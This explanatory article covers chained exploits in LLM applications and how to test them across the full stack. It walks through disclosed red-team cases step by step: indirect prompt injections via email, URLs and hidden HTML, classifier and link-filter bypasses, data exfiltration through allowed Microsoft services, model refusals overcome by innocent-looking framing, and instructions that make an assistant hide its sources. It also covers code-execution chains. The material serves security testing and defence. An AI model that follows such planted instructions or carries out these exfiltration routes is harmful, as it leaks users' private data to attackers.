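# Chained exploits in AI applications and how to test the full stack

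## The parts of an AI application and the weaknesses each can have

An AI application is software that uses a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting how a given text continues. Examples include chatbots on bank websites and coding assistants that edit a programmer's files. Besides the model, an AI application has ordinary components, including a web page, programming interfaces (APIs), a framework through which the model can use other programs, passwords and keys for those programs, and the servers that run it all. Any of these components can have security weaknesses, and an attacker can combine weaknesses that look minor individually. For example, someone who can only send a company an email may be able to read the company's files by exploiting several small flaws in sequence.

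Four layers are enough for testers to describe where a flaw is in an AI application. The model layer consists of the model, its training, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before every conversation) and any classifier that screens its inputs or outputs. The application layer is the code that builds prompts, retrieves documents, displays answers and carries out actions specified in the model's output. The API layer consists of the interfaces that users, other software and the model's tools use to reach the application, along with their login and permission checks. The lowest layer is the hosting infrastructure, which consists of servers, containers (isolated environments in which programs run), databases, cloud permissions, network rules and stored credentials.

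*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) divides the field differently, into eight stages: data collection, pretraining, alignment training, packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting and inference, tool and agent execution, and deployment and maintenance. The first three mostly happen before an application exists, and whoever assesses the application inherits their results. The stages from packaging onward fall within the four layers. The survey looks beyond the model because the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in a system that is allowed to write to a database.

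### One request, step by step

A company might give its staff an assistant that can search internal documents, read the user's mailbox and write to the team calendar. An employee asks it, "When does the new supplier deliver, and can you put it in the calendar?" Answering this request involves crossing several trust boundaries, which are points where data or requests pass from one part of a system to another and should be checked.

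The first step is the login, which belongs to the API layer. The employee signs in, and the server gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with every later request in place of the password. The trust boundary runs between the browser and the server because the person at the browser can change anything it sends. While the cookie is valid, the server treats anyone who presents it as the employee, so it gives about as much access as the password.

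The browser then makes an API call that sends the server the question, the cookie and the conversation number. The API layer, at the edge of the server, needs a further check here, because a valid cookie shows who is asking but not whether that person may open conversation 1041.

Code in the application layer then combines the system prompt, the earlier conversation, a description of the available tools and the employee's question into one prompt. The boundary here, between the developer's instructions and everything other people wrote, is weak for reasons explained below. Developers sometimes also put passwords or private data into the system prompt. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise against this because users can often get a model to reveal its system prompt. They recommend treating it as configuration that an attacker may recover.

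The delivery date is not in the assistant's training data, so the application searches for it. This step is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses the term for a system that pairs a model with a separate store of information, finds what is relevant to the user's query and gives it to the model along with the question. In the example, the search returns an email from the supplier. The search code is part of the application layer, while the documents sit in a database in the hosting infrastructure. Retrieval involves two boundaries. The first is between the employee and documents they may not open. The search should return only permitted documents, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang want the permission check to come before the search so that a forbidden document cannot influence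 the results. The second is between the company and outsiders, because the supplier's email comes from outside and is now part of the prompt.

The model layer receives the assembled text and generates more text. Many companies rent their model from an outside provider, so the prompt may leave their servers at this point. For the safety of this request, however, the boundary the output crosses on its way back matters more, because the prompt contained an outsider's text and the output may serve that outsider's aims. NIST points to designing the application to treat the model as an untrusted component.

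A model can only produce text. To create the calendar entry, it outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, here the calendar and a date. Application code reads the request and carries it out through the calendar's API. If the application then feeds the result back to the model and lets it make further calls until the task is finished, the application is an agent. NIST defines an agent more broadly, as software that interacts with its environment and takes self-directed actions towards a goal that someone else has set. The trust boundary runs between the model's request and the code that executes it, because only the code holds a credential. A check outside the model belongs at this boundary, to confirm that the user is allowed to take the action and that the arguments are valid. In Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's scheme, for instance, the model may propose a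 database query, but a validator and a set of fixed rules determine whether it runs.

Then the application layer displays the answer in a web page. The boundary lies between the model's text and the browser, which will run any code it finds in a page. Before displaying the text, the application has to neutralise anything the browser could run as code.

Finally, the hosting infrastructure keeps logs. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say these should record the prompt, the answer, the retrieved documents, the arguments of each tool call, the permission decisions, the user's approvals and the model version, so that incidents can be investigated afterwards. Such logs contain a good deal of private material, so there is a boundary between the people whose data is in them and the people who can read them. They also contain text written by outsiders, which an internal dashboard may later display.

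### Instructions and data in one text

Suppose the supplier's email contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the employee's recent contracts to an outside address. If the model follows it, that is a prompt injection, meaning text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. This one is indirect because the text arrived in content that the model reads. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the chat. NIST notes that an indirect injection often harms the person using the system. Prompt injections and jailbreaks overlap, but Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use "jailbreak" only for getting a model to break its safety rules. Sending an email is an ordinary task for an assistant and breaks no safety rule, even though an attacker requested it here.

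An older flaw, SQL injection, looks similar. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases, and the flaw arises when an application pastes a visitor's input straight into one of those commands. If a visitor to a shop's website types a fragment of SQL into the search box instead of a product name, the fragment changes the command and the visitor may get back the customer table. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the input to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command.

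Nothing equivalent exists for a language model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. A database treats commands and stored values differently, but a model receives both in one sequence of tokens (words and parts of words) and predicts the next one, so developers have nowhere to enforce the difference. The article concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection the way they prevented SQL injection.

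*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) introduced a score for how well models separate instructions from data, applied it to nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for doing so. Neither rewording the prompts nor further training produced a model that separated them reliably and remained useful. Those models are old now, but the problem persists. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. Developers label each stretch of text with its source, but the models in the study judged the source largely by how the text sounds. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where confusion about the source was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

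Defences at the model layer are still useful. Marking off untrusted text, training a model to prioritise its developer's instructions and screening for known attacks all make attacks less likely to succeed, and David C recommends some of these measures. Some attacks will still get through, though, and an attacker can keep rewording. He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with low privileges induces to act for them. His article passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, once the assistant has read the supplier's email, it should be able to do only what the company would let the supplier do. This is strict and would make the assistant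 less useful. Steve Wilson, who founded the list of the ten main risks for such applications at OWASP, a community project that publishes security guidance, gives similar advice (OWASP, 2026). He recommends assuming that the AI will sometimes be fooled and putting enforceable controls around what it can reach and do.

### Conventional weaknesses around the model

Those controls are ordinary software and can have the same flaws as any other software. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that many practical failures of AI systems come from familiar problems such as weak input validation and excessive privilege. SQL injection, for example, can occur when an application lets the model write database queries from a user's question and runs them unchecked. A few other flaws are also common.

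Cross-site scripting occurs when a page displays someone else's text without neutralising the code in it, so the reader's browser runs that code as if it were part of the site. If a forum displays comments unchanged, one visitor can post a script that every later reader's browser will run. An assistant that displays the model's answer unchanged has the same flaw, except that the script comes from the model's answer instead of a visitor's comment.

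Two defences in the browser limit the damage. A content security policy is a list the site sends with a page, naming the sources from which the page may load scripts, images and other material. If the list allows images only from the company's own servers, a manipulated answer cannot make the browser send stolen text to an attacker's server by requesting an image with the text in its address. The session cookie flags restrict how the browser handles the cookie: HttpOnly hides it from scripts in the page, Secure keeps it off unencrypted connections, and SameSite limits when the browser attaches it to requests that start on other websites. HttpOnly stops a malicious script from copying the employee's cookie, but the script can still make requests from the open page, and the browser will attach the cookie to them.

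The API call above is vulnerable if the server doesn't check who owns each record. An employee who has logged in could then change 1041 to 1042 in the request and read a colleague's conversation.

In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch an address the attacker chooses. A feature that summarises web pages has to fetch them, so an attacker who gives it an address on the company's internal network may get back a page that outsiders can't open. Agents increase this risk because text the model has read can influence which address the tool fetches.

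Programs save complex objects as bytes and rebuild them later, a step called deserialisation. This can be unsafe because, in some formats, the bytes can name code to run during the rebuilding. Loading a file that appears to contain a saved model may therefore run a command on the server.

Excessive cloud permissions are a configuration problem. Every program in a cloud runs under an account, which often has more permissions than the program needs. A document search tool that only needs to read one storage folder might have permission to read all of them and create new users. The extra permissions can go unnoticed because the tool still works as intended.

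Advisories about flaws like these often include a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which is made up of "CVE", a year and a serial number. Each number identifies one publicly disclosed vulnerability, so that vendors, scanners and news reports can all refer to the same one. The number doesn't indicate severity. The lack of a number isn't reassuring either, because a company that fixes a flaw in its own hosted service may never request one.

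### What makes a chain

An exploit chain is a sequence of weaknesses, called links, in which exploiting each one gives the attacker what they need to exploit the next. This may be access, data or a delivery route.

The workplace assistant could have such a chain. Document retrieval delivers an outsider's email into the prompt, and the email's text leads the model to put a script into its answer. The page displays the answer without neutralising the script, so it runs in the employee's browser with the access of the employee's session. The script then requests other conversation numbers, and the API returns colleagues' conversations because it does not check ownership. One of them contains a key to the company's cloud account that somebody once pasted in. The key has far more permissions than its purpose required, so it gives the outsider access to the company's storage.

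A test may also find a list of unrelated bugs. For example, the model will write rude poems, a marketing page sets its cookie without the HttpOnly flag, and an isolated test server runs outdated software. All of these may deserve repair, but none helps an attacker exploit another. Testers can tell a chain from a list by checking what an attacker needs before each weakness becomes useful, and whether an earlier step provides it. The answer depends on the surrounding system, since a missing HttpOnly flag does little harm until an attacker can run a script on the page, and only then becomes a link in a chain.

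Rankings of single risks are a poor guide to chained exploits. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition of the OWASP list ranks prompt injection first and improper output handling last. Improper output handling means passing on a model's text without first treating it as suspect, and in the chain above it lets the attack move from the model into the browser.

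Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe a comparable sequence, in which a malicious document influences retrieval, biases a summary, triggers a tool call and then hides the evidence in the model's report. They argue that an injection detector, a retrieval filter and a tool validator can each work well in isolation and still fail against an attacker who works across all of them. Their paper surveys other people's research and gives no figure for how often this happens. Evidence that it happens at all has to come from disclosed cases.

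## Chains that run from the model through the web application

The most detailed disclosed case comes from the security company Quarkslab. In June 2026 it described a red team exercise, an authorised attack that imitates a real intruder, against one customer's AI application. Its staff started with a low-privileged account on the live system and ended with an administrator's session. To protect the customer, the article shows the attack on a mock-up, an invented medical assistant called FailMed AI, where patients view their medical history and talk to a chatbot. The mock-up also uses a different model because the original is no longer available. Outsiders therefore have only Quarkslab's account of what happened on the customer's system, but it is plausible because every flaw in the chain is a common type.

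### From a patient's chat to an administrator's session

The first link was the application's lack of a limit on the number of prompts. Such limits belong to the API layer, and a missing one mainly costs the operator money, because every answer takes computing time. Here it also made it easy for the attackers to search for a prompt that worked, which can take many attempts because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Quarkslab's team used a tool called Spikee to send a ready-made collection of test prompts, then looked through the answers for odd behaviour. A limit would have slowed them down but probably not stopped them, since the attack needs only one successful prompt.

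The odd behaviour was the second link in the chain. When a prompt told the model to include an image in its answer, the model wrote one in Markdown (a simple notation for headings, hyperlinks and pictures), and the page displayed it. The team worked out a prompt that makes the model summarise the patient's medical data and put the summary into the address of a picture on the attacker's server. When the browser requests the picture, the server receives the summary. An attacker would have to persuade a patient to enter that prompt. The team could already steal data this way, but they kept looking for a more serious attack.

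They then asked the model a question about their health and told it to end its answer with a snippet of HTML, the language of web pages, containing a script. The model copied the snippet, the page inserted the answer unchanged, and the browser ran the script. This is cross-site scripting, and the fault is in the application layer. A strict content security policy might have blocked the script, but the site had no adequate policy. The script gives the attacker almost nothing by itself, because it runs in the attacker's own conversation with the attacker's access. It becomes useful in a chain that gets someone else to display that conversation, because it then runs with that person's access.

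The third link was the session cookie, which belongs to the API layer because it is part of the login. It held a JSON Web Token, a signed piece of text that identifies the user, and the server set the cookie without the HttpOnly, Secure or SameSite flags. The missing HttpOnly flag, harmless alone, let the script read the token and send it to another server. At this stage, however, the team could steal only their own session.

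The attackers still needed a way to get the script into another person's browser, and the fourth link provided it. Each conversation had its own web address with a predictable number in it. The application had no button for sharing a conversation, but the API returned any conversation to any logged-in user who requested it, without checking who owned it. This flaw in the API layer lets users read each other's medical conversations, so it is probably the most serious of the four on its own. The chain instead relied on a victim opening the attackers' conversation. Because of the missing check, the attackers could send its address to anyone with an account.

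The attacker first gets the model to write the script into a conversation, then sends the conversation's address to an administrator with some pretext for opening it. The administrator's browser displays the stored answer and runs the script, which sends the administrator's token to the attacker. The attacker presents the token to the server, which treats the attacker as the administrator. In Quarkslab's engagement, one click by an administrator was enough to take over the whole platform, and a click by a doctor would have exposed that doctor's patient records.

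The model only copies some text into an answer because a user asked it to, and it finishes before the administrator opens the conversation. The web application handles everything after that.

Quarkslab mainly recommends treating the model as untrusted and validating and encoding every answer before displaying it, followed by a strict content security policy and permission checks on conversations. This order makes sense because an ownership check would keep a doctor from opening a stranger's conversation, but an administrator may still have to review other people's conversations, and the script would run then. Setting HttpOnly would protect only the token. Quarkslab does not report whether the customer made the repairs or mention any real attack that used the chain.

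### EchoLeak: instructions in an email

The Quarkslab team faced few working defences. Microsoft 365 Copilot had several, but two research teams found ways to get data out of it, one in 2025 and the other in 2026.

Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. Only people inside the organisation can ask it questions, but outsiders can email those people, and Copilot may retrieve those emails when it answers a question. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, used this to steal data by sending one email. The flaw is CVE-2025-32711.

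The first defence was a classifier in the model layer that screens text for prompt injections. The researchers bypassed it by addressing their instructions to the human recipient of the email and never mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. Ordinary business emails often contain requests too, so a classifier that looks only at the text has little basis for telling them apart from injections. Ravia considers detection difficult for this reason, though not hopeless, and adds that realistic examples for training such classifiers are scarce.

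The email also had to turn up in Copilot's search. Many search systems convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that passages on similar topics have similar lists, and then pick the passages closest to the user's question. A short email on one topic would therefore come up for only a few questions. Aim Labs wrote a very long email, divided it into sections presented as guides to everyday subjects, such as onboarding or leave of absence, and repeated the same instructions in every section. Search systems usually split long documents into pieces, so the email could match many different questions.

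The researchers also considered the subtler method of adding random characters to a text, which changes its embedding but leaves it understandable to a language model. In their test with one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". They could not aim such copies accurately because they did not know which embedding model Copilot uses, or even whether it searches this way. The simple version was enough to make Copilot retrieve the email in answer to questions on various topics, although Ravia gives no success rate.

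Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the outsider's instructions and the company's data were in the same prompt. The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information there and put it into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", because text from someone with no access directs the model to data that only the employee may see. This is the confused deputy problem described earlier, and the application layer had no check against it. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information, Reddy and Gujral (2025) argue that the attack would fail if Copilot never used emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, though they accept that this restriction would make the assistant less useful.

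The attack then had to get past the defences on Copilot's output. The application layer removed external hyperlinks from answers before displaying them, because an employee who clicked a link containing the stolen information would send it to the attacker's server. But the filter recognised only the usual Markdown form, in which the address directly follows the clickable text. It missed the reference form, in which the text carries a label and the address appears elsewhere in the document next to the same label. This gap gave Aim Labs its first complete chain, though the employee still had to click the link.

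So that the user would not have to click, they had the model include an image in its answer. Browsers request images automatically, so displaying the answer would be enough to send the data. The same filter was supposed to remove external images, but it also missed those written in reference form. The browser then blocked the image because the content security policy did not list the attacker's site.

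The researchers therefore searched the allowed sites for a service that would fetch an address on someone's behalf. They first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. They then found one in Microsoft Teams that didn't require this. The browser requested the image from Teams, which the policy permitted, and the Teams server then requested the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data. The policy failed because it restricted which sites the browser could contact but not what those sites' servers could do with the requests.

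Copilot names the sources of its answers, which could have led the employee to the strange email. To prevent this, the attacker added another instruction telling the "recipient" not to mention the email, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out.

EchoLeak is often described as a zero-click attack. The employee does not have to open the email or click on anything, but must still ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. This condition is easily met in a company where people use Copilot every day. Ravia says that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no setting available to an administrator could have prevented the attack.

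According to Reddy and Gujral, Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and both disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. SC Media reported that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks. Reddy and Gujral add that Copilot now strips reference-form hyperlinks and embedded images from incoming external content. They did not test this change or any of the other defences they discuss.

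### SearchLeak: instructions in a web address

About a year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a chain, tracked as CVE-2026-42824, in the part of Copilot that searches a company's data. A link to Copilot's search page can contain a query, which runs when someone clicks the link. Copilot also followed any instructions in the query, so an attacker could write instructions into a link and send it to an employee by email or chat.

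Filtering of suspicious web addresses and any guardrails Copilot applied to the query might have helped at this point. The filtering failed because the address was on a Microsoft domain and only its query was malicious. Varonis had already used the same technique against the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack it named Reprompt, and was surprised that it also worked on the enterprise version, which is supposed to have extra guardrails. Varonis does not name those guardrails, so it is unclear whether an injection classifier like the one in EchoLeak checked the query and failed to detect the attack, or whether the query never reached one.

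The instructions told Copilot to search the employee's mailbox, take the title of an email and put it in the address of an image. Copilot's search is more limited than its chat, but the attacker only needs it to read data. It runs with the employee's permissions, so it can read whatever the employee can.

Microsoft's application layer defended against HTML in Copilot's answers by marking each answer as program code, which makes a browser display HTML as plain text instead of acting on it. But it did this only after Copilot had finished the answer. Like most assistants, Copilot shows its answer while it is still writing, and during that time the HTML on the page was active. The browser therefore requested the image before the defence took effect. Programmers call this a race condition, a flaw in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first.

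The content security policy again kept the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly, but it allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's search-by-image feature takes the address of a picture and fetches the picture to analyse it. The browser sent its request to Bing, and Bing's server then requested the attacker's address, which contained the email title. The attacker could then read the title in the server's log.

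Email titles often contain security codes. An attacker who already has someone's password for another service could try to log in there, then use SearchLeak to read the code that the service sends by email. Varonis also lists calendars, meeting notes, salary data and acquisition plans as at risk. That list follows from what the employee has permission to access, whereas the attack that Varonis describes in detail takes only an email title.

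Microsoft's official record of the flaw, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (4 June 2026), states that Microsoft had already fully fixed it and that nobody had exploited it, but does not give the date of the fix. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although it scored 6.5 out of 10 for severity, against 9.3 for EchoLeak. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* attributes the lower score to the click that the attack requires. Customers had nothing to install, and The Hacker News points out that they could not have repaired or reconfigured the parts that failed, because those run on Microsoft's side. They can only watch for suspicious search URLs and reduce how much material Copilot can search.

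### The same exit in both Copilot chains

The two chains begin differently and become more alike with each step.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| How the instructions arrive | In an email from outside, which Copilot retrieves | In the query of a Microsoft web address |
| What the employee does | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Clicks once |
| Defence against injected instructions | A classifier, which missed instructions addressed to a human reader | Extra enterprise guardrails, which Varonis does not name and which did not stop the query |
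| Defence in the answer | Removal of external hyperlinks and images, which missed the reference form | Marking the answer as code, which came after the browser had requested the image |
| Content security policy | Allowed images from Teams | Allowed images from Bing |
| Service that carried the data out | A Teams service that fetches web content | Bing's search by image |
| Finder | Aim Labs | Varonis |
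| Use in real attacks | None, according to Microsoft | None, according to Microsoft |
| Repair | May 2025 | By 4 June 2026 |

In both cases a trusted Microsoft service delivered the data to the attacker. The employee's browser contacted only sites that the content security policy allowed. The Microsoft service then sent a request to the attacker from its own server, where the browser's policy doesn't apply. This is server-side request forgery. The servers belonged to Teams and Bing, so a tester who examined only Copilot's own code would have found nothing wrong at this step.

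The list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing. Readers of his account of the Teams service could have asked whether other entries on the list did something similar. Varonis recommends that companies look for allowed domains that fetch user-supplied addresses and treat each as a possible way for data to leak out.

Reddy and Gujral give more general advice, which fits these cases less well. They recommend allowing only the company's own sites, only those the application needs, and no wildcards, which are entries that permit every site under a domain. Limiting the list to the company's own sites would not have helped Microsoft, because it owns Teams and Bing. Avoiding wildcards might have helped, because the Teams service was allowed by a wildcard for everything under the Teams domain. A developer who had to enter each site by name would have had a chance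 to ask what that service was for. They also suggest restricting services that fetch content for others, such as by accepting only addresses that the application has signed, which would have dealt with the problem more directly.

Varonis argues that all three links in SearchLeak were necessary. The instructions in the query put an image in the answer, the delay in marking the answer as code lets the browser request that image, and Bing provides a way for the data to leave. That seems right for the attack as Varonis built it, but repairing one link might not keep the data safe, because an attacker may find a replacement. Aim Labs did so during its own research, when it replaced the SharePoint service with the one in Teams.

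### Claude.ai: an upload to the attacker's account

Anthropic's assistant Claude had a similar exit. *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026) describes a chain in Claude.ai, the browser version of Claude. Luz leads research at Oasis Security, which sells software for controlling what AI agents can access. Oasis published the report on 18 March 2026 and named the chain Claudy Day.

The attack could start with a Google advertisement. Google requires an advertisement's displayed address and its destination to be on the same site, so that nobody can advertise under another company's name. Anthropic's site claude.com had an open redirect, a page that forwards visitors to any address contained in the request. An attacker could therefore buy an advertisement that displayed and linked to claude.com, which would forward visitors to a page the attacker had chosen. To someone searching for Claude,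 the advertisement would look like the normal result. Google also lets advertisers upload a list of email addresses and show an advertisement to those people, so the attacker could choose individual victims.

The visitor arrived at Claude.ai with a prompt already in the text box, because the web address can contain the prompt, as with Copilot's search page. Unlike that page, Claude.ai waited for the user to read the text and press Enter. This safeguard failed because of a flaw in the application layer. The text box did not display certain HTML tags, but the application still sent them to the model. An attacker could write instructions inside a tag and put a harmless request next to it, and the user would see only the harmless request but send both. The whole prompt was visible in the conversation afterwards, but by then Claude might already have acted on it.

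The hidden instructions could make Claude search the user's earlier conversations, a standard feature that requires no connection to other services. In Luz's demonstration, Claude searched for a conversation about health. People also discuss their finances and their employers' plans with Claude, and an attacker could request those conversations or leave the selection of sensitive material to the model.

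Getting the data out was harder. Claude has a tool for fetching web pages, but it refused suspicious addresses and was not available in the first exchange of a conversation, which is when the hidden instructions arrive. Claude.ai can also run programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose network rules allowed connections only to sites that supply software packages, some services that collect usage data, and Anthropic's own API.

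Luz first had Claude send the stolen conversation to the API as a prompt, using the attacker's API key. This failed because Anthropic does not show account holders the prompts sent with their keys. But the API also accepts files and stores them in the account that owns the key, so Claude could use the attacker's key to upload the conversation to the attacker's account. The attacker could not download the file directly but could ask Claude to read it out.

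This link spans two layers. The network rule, which is part of the hosting infrastructure, correctly allowed a connection to Anthropic, and the API correctly stored a file for a customer with a valid key. Neither checked whether the key belonged to the person using Claude.

Luz had to present the upload as a harmless programming exercise to overcome the model's resistance. He says this worked consistently, but he gives no number of attempts. *Claude Pirate*, an October 2025 post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, describes more trouble with the same upload method. It worked on the first attempt, but Claude then refused for a long time, apparently because the instructions contained a key in plain view. The method eventually worked again when the suspicious part was surrounded with innocent code.

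Embrace The Red reported the problem to Anthropic on 25 October 2025, almost five months before Oasis published its findings. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as outside the scope of its vulnerability programme because it concerned model safety. Five days later, it said that this had been a mistake and that such reports are in scope. Such a chain is easy to misclassify because following a hidden instruction looks like a model failure, while the fix that Embrace The Red proposed is in the sandbox, which should allow uploads only to the logged-in user's account.

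Anthropic has made this kind of fix in Claude Cowork, an assistant that works with files on the user's computer. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, reported that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated the same upload in Cowork in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Cowork now rejects any API request that does not carry the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works there.

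The state of the repairs in Claude.ai is less clear. Anthropic had fixed the hidden prompt by the time Oasis published its report in March. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026), a summary that Oasis last updated on 27 May, states that Anthropic was still working on the redirect and the file upload. In July, *PromptFiction* (Luz, 2026) reported a further flaw, since repaired, in Claude's desktop application. The technical report on that flaw, Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme*, states that Anthropic has dealt with the delivery by redirect and advertisement, but describes the upload to an attacker's account as something Claude can still do. None of these accounts mentions a real attack that used the chain or reports that Anthropic has closed the upload route in Claude.ai.

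## Chains through APIs, agent frameworks and hosting

Some disclosed chains go beyond stealing data or hijacking a session and end in remote code execution, where the attacker can run commands of their choice on someone else's machine. Only some of these chains pass through the model. Sometimes the attacker first takes over an API or a server, then uses it to control the model's behaviour or the data the model can reach.

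### Running what the model writes

Some applications answer questions about data by having the model write a short program, then running it and displaying the result. If the program runs on the application's own server, anyone who can influence the model's output may be able to run commands there. The attack chains a prompt injection, direct or indirect, with a function such as Python's exec or eval, which runs any text it receives as code. NVIDIA's red team, which has examined dozens of AI applications, counts this among its three most significant findings.

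NVIDIA recommends against passing a model's output to functions that execute code. Instead, the application can work out which action the model is requesting and match it to one of a fixed set of permitted functions. If the application must run generated code, it should do so in a sandbox. Filters offer weaker protection. In an example from NVIDIA's red team, the attacker wrapped the command in several layers of text, some to evade the filters and some to get around the prompts that a software library added.

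Liu, Deng and colleagues searched for this problem systematically in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2024). Their tool, LLMSmith, analyzes a framework's source code and traces paths from the functions that application developers use to functions that execute code. They found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks: 19 allowed remote code execution, and one let an attacker read and write arbitrary files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17. The team then tested 51 applications that looked likely to have inherited such a flaw and successfully attacked 17 of them, 16 through remote code execution and one through SQL injection. Because they chose applications they already suspected, the result doesn't show how common such flaws are among AI applications in general.

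Frameworks still have such flaws. Microsoft (2026) found two in Semantic Kernel, its own open-source framework for building agents. To demonstrate the first, CVE-2026-26030, its researchers built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search tool with the city "Paris", and the framework builds and evaluates a short Python expression that keeps only the records for that city.

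The framework pasted the city into the expression without neutralising it, so a "city" that contained code became part of the program, as in SQL injection. The developers had foreseen this and added a validator, which accepted only one form of expression and rejected a list of dangerous names. The framework also ran the expression without Python's built-in functions. The researchers' input had the permitted form, used names missing from the list and reached the operating system through objects that Python provides even without the built-in functions. One prompt opened the calculator on the machine that ran the agent.

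To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs some way to influence the agent's input, and the agent's search tool must use the framework's in-memory store with its default filter. The repaired validator relies mainly on an allowlist instead of the old blocklist, so it rejects any expression containing elements other than those listed, such as comparisons and arithmetic. Microsoft's security database entry, *CVE-2026-26030*, rates the flaw 9.9 out of 10 and records no exploitation. For anyone who can't update, GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists avoiding the in-memory store in production as a workaround.

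The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, let an attacker escape a sandbox. Semantic Kernel can run an agent's code in a container in the cloud, and it has functions that copy files between the container and the host, the machine the agent itself runs on. In the .NET version, the developers had accidentally marked the download function as a tool the model could call. The function also didn't check where on the host it saved the file. An injected prompt could make the agent write a malicious script inside the container and then download it into the host's Windows Startup folder, where it would run the next time someone signed in.

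Each of the two tools looks acceptable by itself, because one runs code in a sandbox, where it can do no harm, and the other copies a file. Microsoft broke the chain by removing the download function from the model's tools. It also added a check on the destination for developers who call the function from their own code. An attacker could also use an injected prompt to make the upload function copy files, such as the host's login keys, from the host into the sandbox.

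*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer chain of this type, from one of the more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team that the paper draws on. The testers used prompt injections in languages with little training data to discover the names of internal Python functions. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions. Running the script sent private user data out of the system. The paper uses this operation to argue for testing whole systems, but it doesn't name the product or describe a repair.

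An application that doesn't run generated code can still be vulnerable if it acts on the model's answer with broad cloud permissions. *How a Single Prompt Bypassed Amazon Bedrock’s Content Moderation* (gfuzzer, 2026) describes a test for an unnamed client of the security company Synack. The client's application passed users' questions through a small cloud program to Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting models. The tester started with access to the API that accepts those questions.

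The first check, a filter for suspicious keywords, failed because gfuzzer phrased the request as a routine compliance audit, asking for a list of the files in a confidential storage area and a sample of the newest one. Bedrock's moderation also let the request through. It screens for toxic or harmful material, and an audit request contains none. The cloud program's account had permission to read far more files than it needed, so the answer included details of the storage area and part of a file. The application then stored the answer or returned excerpts without checking the content, and gfuzzer could repeat the procedure to get more.

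The article doesn't explain how the model's text led to files being read in the client's system. In its laboratory version, application code searches the model's answer for the words "list" or "bucket" and, if it finds either, lists the storage contents with its own credentials. If the client's code worked like that, a better prompt filter would have helped little, since a harmless answer containing either word would have had the same effect. Restricting the application's account to the files it needs would limit the damage whatever the model writes. gfuzzer recommends this, along with validating the output before the application acts on it, but doesn't report whether the client did either.

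### LangGraph: an invented memory

In the next cases, the attacker doesn't need to send the model a prompt. LangGraph, a framework for agents that have to remember what they have done, saves a checkpoint (a record of the agent's state) after each step and loads it when needed. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), a report from the security company Check Point, describes how two flaws in this checkpoint system combine to allow remote code execution.

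An application built on LangGraph may let users browse earlier checkpoints and filter them, for example by step number. LangGraph parameterised the filter's values but inserted its field names directly into the SQL command. An attacker who could choose the filter could therefore put SQL in a field name and make the database return an extra, fabricated row containing a checkpoint the attacker had written.

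LangGraph then deserialised the checkpoint. This was unsafe because a checkpoint could specify any Python function and the argument to call it with. The attacker's checkpoint specified the function that runs operating-system commands, so the server ran the attacker's command.

Without the SQL injection, the deserialisation flaw is useful only to someone who can already change stored checkpoints. The Hacker News (2026) mentions this condition and gives the flaw a severity score of just 6.8 out of 10. The injection removes the condition by adding an invented row to the results of one query, without changing the database.

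The chain threatens companies that run LangGraph on their own servers, store checkpoints in SQLite and pass a user's filter to the history function. Porat found the same type of injection in the version for the Redis database, and Check Point counts those deployments as exposed too. The managed service from LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, uses PostgreSQL and is not vulnerable. A test copy that uses a different database from the live system could therefore miss the chain.

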